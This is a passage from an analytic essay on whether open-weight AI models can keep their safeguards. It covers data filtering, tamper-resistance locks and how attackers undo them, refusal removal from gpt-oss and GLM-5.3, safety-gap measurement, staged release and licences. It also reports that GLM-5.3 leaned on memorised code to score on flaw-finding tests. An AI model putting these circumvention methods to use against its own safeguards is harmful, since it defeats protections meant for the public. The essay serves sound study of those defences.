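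In November 2022, Stability AI moved the safeguard into the training data by removing most sexual images before training Stable Diffusion 2.0. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse, and wrote that "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model" (quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*). A model that can draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them, so the company had to leave out one or the other.

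Users noticed the difference at once. In a forum thread called *Stable Diffusion v2*, someone who ran a Twitter image bot asked how to turn the safety checker back on, since it seemed to be off by default. Another user replied that the new model was supposed to be safe already, and that changing this would take fine-tuning on new data.

Many others were angry, only partly because of sexual content. The new version also made it harder to draw celebrities and no longer imitated particular artists on request. Fortune (2022) reports that these last changes came from how the model interpreted text, not from removing the artists' pictures. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*, the loss of artists' names angered people most. One user quoted by Creative Bloq complained that the model could not create something it had not been trained on, while another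 reassured people that retrained versions would soon produce naked celebrities again.

About two weeks later Stability AI released version 2.1, which loosened the filter to fix a problem that most users could see. The company said the earlier filter had removed too many ordinary pictures of people, which made the model worse at drawing them, and that the new one still excluded adult content. The keyword list had also removed harmless material, in its case biology.

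Many users reportedly stayed with version 1. This is plausible, and version 1.5 did remain a common starting point for community models, but complaints don't show how many people stayed or why. Some might have kept the old version for the artists' names, for its better pictures of people, or because their favourite add-ons didn't work with the new one. We therefore can't tell from this episode how many users a filter for sexual images alone would drive away.

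Stability AI's removal of sexual images from its training data shows that the users a filter is meant to restrain have the most reason to avoid the filtered model. Users will move to a new version if its improvements are worth more to them than whatever is missing. People who never wanted sexual images lost nothing directly, while those who wanted them could keep version 1, which the company could not recall.

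Filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data should provoke much less resistance, because very few users would notice that anything was missing. A developer could probably do this without losing customers, as long as the filter was precise enough to leave ordinary biology in. But the few people who wanted the weapons knowledge could still use an older or rival model that had it.

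## How much delay can a technical lock guarantee?

Enough further training has undone nearly every safeguard described so far, so some researchers treat resistance as delay and ask whether a developer can prove that undoing a safeguard will take at least a certain amount of work. Three papers from 2026 suggest that nobody can yet prove it will take much. One lock stops ordinary fine-tuning almost completely, but an informed attacker can undo it with a few times the usual work. Another makes fine-tuning take several times more work, but people who share one unlocked copy avoid most of it. The third paper proves that a model can hold no measurable information about a harmful task and still learn it in one step.

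### Why rescaling slows learning

Fine-tuning works by gradient descent. A program calculates how the model's error, or loss, would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss. For a single weight w,

new w = w − η × slope

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that w starts at 1, that the attacker wants it to be 2, and that the loss is ½(w − 2)². The slope is then w − 2. With η at 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, and removing 99 per cent of it takes 44 steps.

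Now take a model with two weights, x and y, which both start at 1 and which the attacker wants to move to 2. The loss is

½(x − 2)² + ½(y − 2)²

This also takes 44 steps, because the two weights learn side by side. Before releasing the model, however, the developer can replace x with a weight p of 0.01 and have the model multiply p by a fixed 100. The model's outputs are exactly the same, since 100 × 0.01 = 1, but the loss becomes

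½(100p − 2)² + ½(y − 2)²

At the old learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves p from 0.01 to 10.01, so 100p equals 1,001 instead of 2. Each further step multiplies the error by 999. To keep p from diverging, the attacker needs a learning rate below 0.0002. At 0.0001, p reaches its target in one step, but y's remaining error shrinks by only a ten-thousandth per step, so y needs about 46,000 steps.

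The slope's rate of change, called curvature, is now 10,000 times as large along p as along y. The direction with the most curvature limits the learning rate, so the model learns far more slowly in the flatter directions.

The effect can be larger in a real network, where one weight matrix is multiplied by the factor and the next is divided by it. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple two-matrix model that scaling by a factor a makes the ratio between the greatest and least curvature grow at least in proportion to a⁴. In experiments with a = 100, plain gradient descent either failed or learned extremely slowly. Adam, a common training method that adjusts the step for each weight separately, still worked at every learning rate tested, though more slowly than before.

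Users can also detect such a lock, and anyone who notices the factor of 100 can remove it about as easily as the developer added it.

### A strong lock that is cheap to undo

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, developed rescaling into a lock for large models and then proved a limit on how much it can achieve. They start from standard results about gradient descent. If the loss is smooth, the number of steps that guarantees an almost flat slope, ε, is

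k = (L × D ÷ ε)²

Here D is the distance from the released weights to a solution, and L is the limit on how quickly the slope can change, so it is at least as large as the greatest curvature. If the loss is also bowl-shaped and the attacker uses the best method that relies only on slopes, the number of steps grows with the square root of L. Making L 100 times larger therefore multiplies the steps by 10,000 in the first case and by 10 in the second. These formulas give the number of steps that is enough in a bad case, so a particular attack may need fewer.

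A developer who wants k to be large could try to surround the released weights with dead ends, put the weights far from any harmful solution, or increase the curvature. Rosati and colleagues reject dead ends because they are rare in large networks and very hard to find on purpose. A pretrained model needs only small changes to learn a new task, so distance doesn't help much either, and curvature is the remaining option.

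A lock called SpecDef greatly amplifies a few components of selected weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. Applying it to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of a billion, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on general tests changed by at most about a point.

The researchers then tried to restore biology knowledge that the Llama model had unlearned. Earlier unlearning methods failed within about 70 steps at the highest learning rate tested. With SpecDef and a multiplier of 10,000, fine-tuning ruined the model every time before it could relearn the material. Preventing the model from learning to give harmful answers was harder. Some fine-tuning runs still succeeded with a multiplier of 10,000, and only a multiplier of a million stopped them all. Smaller multipliers sometimes made fine-tuning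 faster, because they enlarged the steps without making them unstable.

All of this assumes an attacker who doesn't try to undo the lock. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who understands it can reduce its largest multiplier, M, to

M^(1/k)

by making the model about k times larger (k no longer stands for steps here). A multiplier of a million falls to 1,000 in a model twice the size, to 100 in one three times the size, and to 10 in one six times the size. If the developer raises the multiplier to a trillion, the attacker needs a model twelve times the size to bring it down to 10. Squaring the strength of the lock has only doubled the attacker's work.

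The test used a model with 360 million parameters, whose refusals could be trained away in ten steps without the lock. The lock roughly doubled the model's size. Undoing it then required a model about four times larger again for a multiplier of 100,000, and about ten times larger for a multiplier of ten million. With the larger multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7, and memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, which many home graphics cards can hold.

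The proof covers every lock that works by raising curvature, provided the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices can't amplify signals much. It doesn't show whether another kind of lock could do better.

SpecDef could still prevent a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals. But it blocks fine-tuning regardless of subject, so a hospital could not adapt the model to its own records. Rosati and colleagues hope later versions will block only certain kinds of training.

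### Making training cost more than use

Sakamoto and colleagues at Apple rely on a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. During training, it must work backward through the layers to calculate gradients, so it has to either store those activations or recompute them.

The Apple lock replaces one of the main components in each layer of a model with a chain of about 140 very thin layers. The chain is trained to imitate the original component and has about as many weights. People who only run the model notice little difference, at least with well-optimised software, but anyone who trains it has to work back through every chain.

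The researchers measure the strength of a lock by comparing two costs:

κ = cheapest way to adapt the locked model ÷ cheapest way to adapt the original

Both quantities are measured in processor-hours, for the same task and the same final performance. The definition assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the lock works, and it counts the processor-hours used in trial and error. It is demanding because "cheapest" covers every attack that anyone might invent, while an experiment can only give the ratio for the attacks somebody tried.

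For a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning the locked model took 109 times as many processor-hours as getting the original to the same loss. Sakamoto and colleagues warn that this figure overstates the lock's strength, because it includes delays that better software would remove. They therefore calculate a floor from the arithmetic alone. The original needed 4.8 times fewer word fragments to reach the locked model's best loss, and the locked model needed a third more arithmetic per fragment because it had to recompute activations:

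4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4

For the 1.7-billion-parameter version, the headline ratio was 189 and the floor was 13.3. The original model also went on to reach a lower loss than the locked model ever did.

Those results come from fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles. The researchers also pretrained their own models and fine-tuned them on a collection of harmful answers. The unlocked model needed 3.2 times fewer fragments to match the locked model's best loss at 0.6 billion parameters, but only 1.9 times fewer at 8 billion. They measured how well the models predicted harmful answers, and did not check how harmful the models' own answers became. When the models were trained to classify sentences as positive or negative, the locked and unlocked ones needed almost the same number of steps, probably because they had already learned most of what the task required. Removing refusals could be similarly easy,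 since the knowledge that refusals withhold is already in the weights.

The lock makes the model less capable and slower for legitimate users. It reduced the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on a broad knowledge test from 73.0 to 58.1 per cent. Sakamoto and colleagues attribute the drop to brief imitation training and the use of different data from Qwen3's own, and expect a developer locking its own model to lose less. With the deepest version of the lock, the model took 2.35 times as long as the original to process a batch of short prompts, but only 1.22 times as long for very long ones.

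An attacker can also convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. On the smallest Qwen3 model, this took about as much computation as 50 fine-tuning runs, slightly more than it took to create the lock. The recovered model was still improving when the researchers stopped, so a complete recovery would take more, and an attacker without the developer's training data would do somewhat worse. Someone who wants to adapt the model only once has no reason to do this. But if one attacker shares the recovered model with a thousand others, the computation comes to a twentieth of a fine-tuning run per person.

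### No information, one step

Filtering and unlearning are supposed to leave nothing in the model to recover. Deeb and Roger counted unlearning as successful if the weights revealed nothing about the right answers. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) that meeting such a standard does not guarantee any delay.

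Their proof uses a model with a single weight, a. It receives an input X, which is either +1 or −1, and outputs a × X. The harmful task is to repeat the input, so the right answer always equals X. The developer releases the model with a = 0. It now outputs 0 whatever the input, and nobody can tell anything about the right answer from that. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², which has a slope of −1 at the start. With a learning rate of 1, the first step gives

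a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and the model answers perfectly. The weight can be 0 because the developer filtered out every example of the task, so the result applies to filtering as well as unlearning. A separate part of the model can meanwhile do useful work, which the attack leaves alone.

A slightly larger model, with output a × b × X, shows why information is the wrong thing to measure. If the developer releases it with a = 0 and b = 1, it also recovers in one step. If both weights are 0, both slopes are 0 and gradient descent never changes the weights, although a tiny random change to them would let it start. The two versions give identical outputs and contain equally little information about the task, so no test of that information could determine which one recovers in one step.

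This is a narrow result. The model recovers at once because its input already contains the answer and the attacker's examples show it what to do. The proof does not affect the strongest argument for data filtering, which is that material on weapons is hard to find. Rosati and colleagues agree that filtering and unlearning can slow an attack, but they object to treating the absence of information as proof that these methods will slow one.

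Scaling also has this effect in real models. In one run with a small language model that had unlearned a task, a rescaling that left its outputs unchanged cut relearning from 280 steps to 25. Rescaling also let the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model catch up with the unfiltered one on the biology questions used to train both, though it stayed six points behind on questions outside the training set.

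### Who pays for a break

If breaking a lock takes effort C and N people share the result, as they did with DVDs, the effort per person averages about C ÷ N, compared with C if everyone has to break their own copy.

The figures below are illustrative. They assume 1,000 users and use Maiwald and colleagues' estimate that a long fine-tuning attack takes about ten hours on one processor and costs $50.

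| | Original lock | Lock 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one break | $50 | $5,000 |
| Cost per user if one break serves everyone | $0.05 | $5 |
| Cost per user if each copy needs its own break | $50 | $5,000 |
| Total for 1,000 separate breaks | $50,000 | $5 million |

The stronger lock multiplies every figure by 100. A cost of $5 would deter hardly anyone who wants an unrestricted model, whereas $5,000 would deter most. But if 100,000 users split the cost, removing even the stronger lock would cost five cents each, and this shared cost is what applies to open-weight models.

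The calculation leaves out that somebody has to spend the whole $5,000 before the community can share the result. A stronger lock therefore helps mainly by making it less likely that anyone tries to remove it. It might well deter a student working alone, but it would be less of an obstacle to a forum whose members already donate computing power to each other, and no obstacle to a company or a government.

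Attackers can shorten the delay by using more processors. If one lock takes ten processor-hours to remove, a lock 100 times stronger takes 1,000. That is about six weeks on one processor but less than three days on sixteen, if the work divides evenly. A developer cannot promise a delay in weeks without knowing how much hardware the attackers have.

### The ceiling set by other models

Users will not pay more to break a lock than it would cost them to use something else. If S is the cost of switching to another model of similar ability, or of waiting for one, the most each user will pay is

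the smaller of C ÷ N and S, when one break serves everyone

the smaller of C and S, when each copy needs its own break

Suppose S is $20 in the example above. If each copy needs its own break, users would rather switch than pay even the original $50, so making the lock 100 times stronger adds nothing. If they share one break, the stronger lock raises each user's cost from five cents to $5, which is still below the $20 ceiling.

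The most a lock can cost a rich attacker is the price of building a comparable model. Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker has much less money than this, because someone who could afford it could train a new model or use the locked model's answers to train one, and no lock on the weights can prevent that. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes another defence against harmful fine-tuning, also considers only attackers with small budgets.

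The longest delay a lock can guarantee is much shorter for most people, because they can switch to models that other developers give away. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open. A perfect lock on one of those open models would have left users three others to choose from.

The best open model would not keep its lead for long. In early December, by Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the best closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. If Moonshot had locked Kimi perfectly, American developers would still match its present score in about 84 days, provided they fell no further behind the closed models. Another Chinese developer might match it sooner.

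The maximum delay would be longer if a company published a locked model as capable as the best closed ones. Based on Epoch AI's average lag, users would wait about four months for an open equivalent. For hacking ability, the wait would be six or seven months by Barry's estimate. A lock could therefore be useful for longer on a model with a rare and dangerous ability than on one that is only good at conversation.

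### What a guarantee would have to cover

Rosati and colleagues' October paper defines a guarantee as a minimum number of training steps that holds for every attack in a stated family. The developer has to specify which weights the attacker can train, which training method and learning rates the attacker can use, and how the attacker can change the model before training. If rescaling the weights takes little compute, the minimum has to hold for whichever rescaled version learns fastest.

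A developer can make the proof easier by choosing a narrow family of attacks, but the guarantee is then less useful. *Gradient Immunity* assumes that freezing, encryption or some other means protects a small part of the model that matters for safety, and that the attacker changes only the exposed weights. Freezing doesn't stop someone who has the whole model file, because they can train any part of it. Encryption could stop them, but only if they can't get the key while the model runs.

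A lock that slows training also guarantees no protection against tampering that needs no training. Besides direct edits to the weights, Casper and colleagues list steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, and pruning, which removes parts of the model.

For a community, the most important figure is the money or computing power needed to produce the first good copy, because members can then share it. The Apple lock's ratio of 109, or even 6.4, compares one adaptation of a locked model with one adaptation of an unlocked one, which is irrelevant to everyone who can use the first attacker's copy. A useful guarantee would state the least money or computing power that any attacker needs to produce one capable, unrestricted copy, including preparing the model and searching for settings. None of the three papers gives such a figure.

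### When delay alone is worth having

Delay is valuable if defenders can use it to remove the danger, as they can with software flaws. According to an October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. Once users install an update, an attack on the flaw it fixes no longer works on them, so a lock that held until after the update arrived would have protected them.

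A technical lock would protect software users for only one period, which starts when the developer publishes the model and ends when somebody shares an unlocked copy. A lock that held for six weeks would help with flaws that users patched during those weeks. After that, anyone could use the unlocked copy to attack each new flaw as soon as its fix became public.

Delay is most useful against a limited set of existing problems, such as old software flaws that defenders can find and fix with the strongest closed models before open ones catch up. It helps less against recurring dangers, such as fraud, or dangers that defenders have no plan to reduce. Knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon will be just as dangerous after a six-week delay, unless defenders use that time to make such a weapon harder to build or less deadly.

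## How can a developer judge a release whose safeguards will be removed?

A developer that expects users to remove its model's safeguards can remove them first. It makes its own unrestricted copy, measures what that copy can do, and publishes the original only if it could accept everyone having the copy. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. The test can give the developer a reason not to release the weights, but it doesn't make the model safer. It is also hard to decide how much ability is too much. A year after gpt-oss came out, the Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which is far more capable at hacking, after a delay of two weeks.

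### Building the attacker's version

Developers had usually estimated the danger of an open release by how often the finished model refused harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI objected that this measures the model before anyone has altered it. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least $1 million of computing power, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

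The researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, with little or no loss of general ability. Then they tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in two fields. They used OpenAI's best methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for successful attempts. In biology, the training covered specialist questions, web research and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In hacking, the model practised on capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles about breaking into deliberately vulnerable software. They kept the professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

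They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that they ran without its refusals. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, so a version of gpt-oss that did no better than o3 should be below it too.

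The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It outscored human experts on a test of long written answers but not on a test of debugging laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was also weaker than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology without significantly advancing it. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

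The comparison with other open models probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous, relative to them, than it is, because the researchers did not give the other models the same dangerous training. The comparison with o3 offers limited reassurance, because a score close to o3's doesn't show how far gpt-oss is below the "High" level. OpenAI was already treating a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as having reached that level. Most of the biology tests also used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

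A community may later find something the testers missed, as with tests of tamper resistance. There was some evidence that no easy gains remained, because the model's scores on two biology tests did not improve when the researchers had it answer each question many times and took the most common answer.

The finding about hacking was soon out of date. In August 2025 Wallace and colleagues judged the best models to be well below expert human hackers. The following April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. The weights of gpt-oss hadn't changed, so the decision to publish them may still have been right, but a developer can't reuse the finding for its next model.

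### When every release adds only a little

OpenAI gave more weight than in its earlier releases to marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people can already do with existing models. If people can download an equally capable model elsewhere, keeping this one private prevents very little. A rough way to write the argument is

added harm = h × t

where h is the extra harm per month that people could do with the new model instead of the best existing open one, and t is the number of months until somebody else publishes a model just as good. OpenAI argued that h was small for gpt-oss. When h is large, a developer who still wants to publish has to argue that t is short, which is a guess about its competitors.

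This reasoning becomes a problem when many developers use it. If each publishes whenever its model scores no more than 4 points above the best open one, the best open model could be 40 points better after ten releases, and every developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. On SecureBio's tests, gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 by 3 to 5 points, which is about the size of one such step.

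The reasoning can still be correct for each developer individually. If nine others have published similar models, the tenth prevents hardly any harm by holding back. But following this reasoning doesn't stop the climb. To do that, a developer also needs a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, that doesn't move when a rival publishes something. However, a fixed limit works only while every developer capable of crossing it observes one.

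The judgment also depends on which existing models the developer compares the release with. Wallace and colleagues included o3 without its refusals partly because attackers might trick a closed model into helping, or split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. That is reasonable if such tricks work, but if the closed model's safeguards hold, an open model of equal ability gives attackers a good deal of help they couldn't get from the closed one.

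### How much the refusals were hiding

A developer without OpenAI's resources can run a simpler version of the test. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, published software that compares a model before and after its safeguards are gone. They estimate

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP's multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it agrees to answer. These requests come from a new set of 283 on biological weapons, 312 on chemical weapons and 516 on cyberattacks. The safety gap is a measure's value after the safeguards are removed minus its value before.

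They applied this to Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of between 0.5 and 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap widened as models grew. Suppose, for example, that a small and a large model both comply with 5 per cent of dangerous requests before their safeguards are removed and 95 per cent afterwards, but the small one answers 40 per cent of the questions correctly and the large one 80 per cent. The gap is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36 for the small model and 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 for the large one. Compliance rises by the same amount in both, so the large model's gap is wider only because it answers more questions correctly.

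This estimate is crude. A model with no relevant knowledge that complies with every request would score 0.25 by guessing. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the model is as accurate on the requests it used to refuse as on harmless quiz questions. Dombrowski and colleagues would have preferred a test in which experts check the answers to realistic dangerous requests, but they knew of none, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

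The gap is also the wrong basis for a release decision, because a model with no refusals has a gap of zero however dangerous it is. The decision should depend on what the model can do once the safeguards are gone. The gap measures how badly a developer would have misjudged the model by testing only the finished product. Testing only the finished product was apparently normal practice in 2025. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested altered versions of their models. Meta mentioned assessing weapons risks but published neither its methods nor its results.

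### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3, a model with 753 billion parameters, on 14 August 2026. The company made it by further training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on programming and other long tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, that training deliberately included practice at finding security flaws. GLM-5.3 was therefore released with much of the training that OpenAI had to add to a special version of gpt-oss to learn what a hacking specialist built on it could do.

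The model also became much better at turning flaws into working attacks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes this improvement as more than the company had intended. Z.ai said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it strengthened its controls and let selected security partners test the model. It was already selling access to the model through its own servers, where it could still block users.

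Developers can check marginal risk using Z.ai's figures for ExploitBench, a test of building attacks on hardened software. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are closed models, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.

| Model | Weights | ExploitBench score | GLM-5.3's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open since June | 24.4% | 30.0 points |
| Kimi K3 | Open since July | 32.2% | 22.2 points |
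| GLM-5.3 | Open since August | 54.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 76.5% | −22.1 points |
| Mythos 5 | Closed | 78.0% | −23.6 points |

The baseline is sound, since CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also scored Kimi K3 at 32 per cent. GLM-5.3 was a large step beyond the models attackers could already download, and the defence OpenAI gave for gpt-oss would not have applied to it. It looks unremarkable compared with the best closed models. In a test described in the launch report by Baptista and Chen, it completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5, which attackers couldn't download, completed 247. The next developer to publish a model at this level will be able to use OpenAI's defence, because GLM-5.3 is now the baseline.

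### What other testers found

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic published its own assessment on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

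*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports Anthropic's other results. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent, Mythos Preview in 6 per cent and GLM-5.2 in none. One researcher left GLM-5.3 working for a day on a private copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

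Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or governments come to see open-weight models as unsafe. It also chose the techniques it used against the safeguards, so its comparison with Claude is the finding that most needs independent replication. Others have largely confirmed what it reported about GLM-5.3 itself. Japan's AI Safety Institute also tested the model's ability to develop attack code and found it more than twice its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」* on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). Irregular, a security testing company, ran the published weights through 13 simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026).

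Irregular also found a reason to discount some scores. In a separate test, its researchers planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80 per cent of the successful runs they examined. Remembering the original program makes a planted flaw easier to spot, but it would help much less with a flaw that was already in the original. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code this way, so the problem affects the absolute scores more than the comparison with Mythos Preview.

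Z.ai's best-known figure, 84.5 per cent on a test called CyberGym, is also weak evidence that its model can find new flaws, because the test mostly involves reproducing known ones. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's developers looked for unknown flaws, people had to sort through 759 crashes to confirm nine.

### Did the attacks come?

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, answered the warnings on 6 October in a post called "The cyber risk discourse is broken". GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month by then, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought even a leak of Mythos Preview itself in April would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". He called the warnings a falsifiable prediction that was on course to fail. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, likewise reported that nobody had publicly attributed a serious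 attack to the model.

Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by the post but was nervous about it, and that "fine" may have been the wrong word for a costly and disruptive change in how companies maintain software. He added that an exploit is only one step in an attack. For example, someone with a malicious web page for Firefox users still has to get them to visit it.

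The events of October are weak evidence for either side. Defenders often report the disclosed flaws, so a rise in disclosures may mean that they are using these models well. Lambert mentions a large suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but he doesn't link it to any model, and cryptocurrency companies suffered such thefts long before GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the security company Dream found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. This is evidence that attackers use open tools, but it predates Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights.

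The lack of attributed attacks is weak evidence that there were none, because neither the developer nor the victims can usually tell which model an attacker used. joshuasaxe181906's Substack post *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* argues that private AI agents would help criminals with many parts of their work instead of one spectacular break-in. That harm would appear as an increase in ordinary crime. The quiet weeks are evidence against the most alarming forecasts, such as Rob Wiblin's remark in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster". But they don't show that the extra harm is small, and a month or two is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool.

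### What two weeks gave defenders

On the day it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai opened a website listing flaws that its models had found, including some in the Linux kernel and in VMware and Apache software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, and names Tsinghua University, Tencent's Xuanwu Lab and the security firm Qi An Xin among Z.ai's partners. This work was useful, but the two-week delay can't have produced it, because Z.ai announced the total when the delay began. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers, which it could do without keeping the weights private.

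The two-week delay gave partners time to find more flaws and software makers time to fix those already reported. Security researchers commonly give a maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, and users then have to install the fix. Two weeks would be enough for little more than the most urgent fixes by well-staffed companies.

Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders much longer than Z.ai's two weeks. From the model's announcement on 7 April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, defenders had about 20 weeks with a model of similar ability that attackers could not download. Z.ai's two weeks came at the end of that period and made it about a tenth longer. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Both companies' totals count all flaws found, whether or not they were repaired. The 20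 weeks depended on no other developer publishing an equivalent model sooner, which Anthropic could not control.

Z.ai had also promised to use the time to strengthen the model's safeguards, but Anthropic's results suggest that any improvement was slight. Z.ai had reason to expect difficulty, because five weeks before the launch, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had described the previous model's safeguards and security as mixed. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model once it released the weights.

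GLM-5.3 also gives defenders a stronger tool for investigating attacks. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the leading American models refused to help. In June, Lawfare published an argument that keeping models like GLM-5.3 from attackers is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on stronger security. That may be right in the long run, but the release date still matters because stronger security takes time to put in place.

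### When a staged release can change the decision

A staged release, like a technical lock, gives defenders time, which is most useful against software flaws. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, the main use of the private stage is to let the developer find out, before making a decision it can't reverse, how much help an altered copy would give.

The private stage can serve that purpose only if a bad result would stop the release. Z.ai gave a release date at the outset and released the weights roughly on time, about three weeks before the first government assessment. A developer could instead state beforehand which abilities in an altered copy would make it keep the weights private, give that copy to outside testers, and set the release date after they report. The testers would need the altered copy because the finished model's refusals can hide most of what it can do, as with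 gpt-oss.

A long private stage delays the release while competitors keep publishing. If Z.ai had waited two months, it would have lost much of its lead over other open models, and a rival might have published an equivalent. The developer and the public therefore have little to gain from a long private stage when the model is only slightly better than the open alternatives. The case for one is strongest with a model like GLM-5.3, which was well ahead of anything people could already download.

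## Can licences, hosting sites, laws and hardware restrain reuse after release?

After a release, the developer cannot control other people's copies of the weights, but users usually get their copies through third parties. Websites can refuse to host a model, card companies can stop serving sites that do host it, and prosecutors can charge people who make or keep certain models. Payment companies have had the quickest effect so far, and licences have done little to restrain individuals. A developer can also keep control by never releasing a complete, usable model, but users then lose much of what they wanted from open weights.

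### Licences

Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which covered its earlier open-weight Gemma models, forbids "attempts to override or circumvent safety filters". The *Gemma Terms of Use* make that policy part of the licence, so anyone who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. A lawyer could argue over whether "safety filters" includes refusals trained into the weights, but the same clause also forbids deliberately making Gemma, or a model derived from it, violate the policy. That would cover many uses of an altered copy.

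The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, standard software licences that many open-weight developers use, have no such clause. They let anyone use, change and redistribute the work, provided they keep the legal notices. Removing the refusals from a model released under either licence does not breach it.

Google switched Gemma to Apache 2.0 in spring 2026. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) praises the new licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development", and noze's *Gemma 4 moves to Apache 2.0* describes the old usage clauses as ambiguous. A careful company had to work out what those clauses allowed before it built on Gemma, while anyone who wanted an unrestricted model could ignore them. Other developers still write their own terms. For example, the official page for GLM-5.3 lists a custom licence.

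The old Gemma terms did not stop people from altering the models. 10a Labs finished collecting its data shortly before Gemma 4 came out, so the Gemma models it counted were subject to the prohibition. Gemma was the second most common Western source of altered models, after Llama, and accounted for roughly a tenth of the collection. The terms may still have deterred some people; nobody knows how many would have altered Gemma without them.

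No developer appears to have sued anyone for removing refusals from an open-weight model. The people responsible are often anonymous, may live abroad and rarely have much money. Someone who downloads an altered copy from a third party may never have agreed to the original terms, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights.

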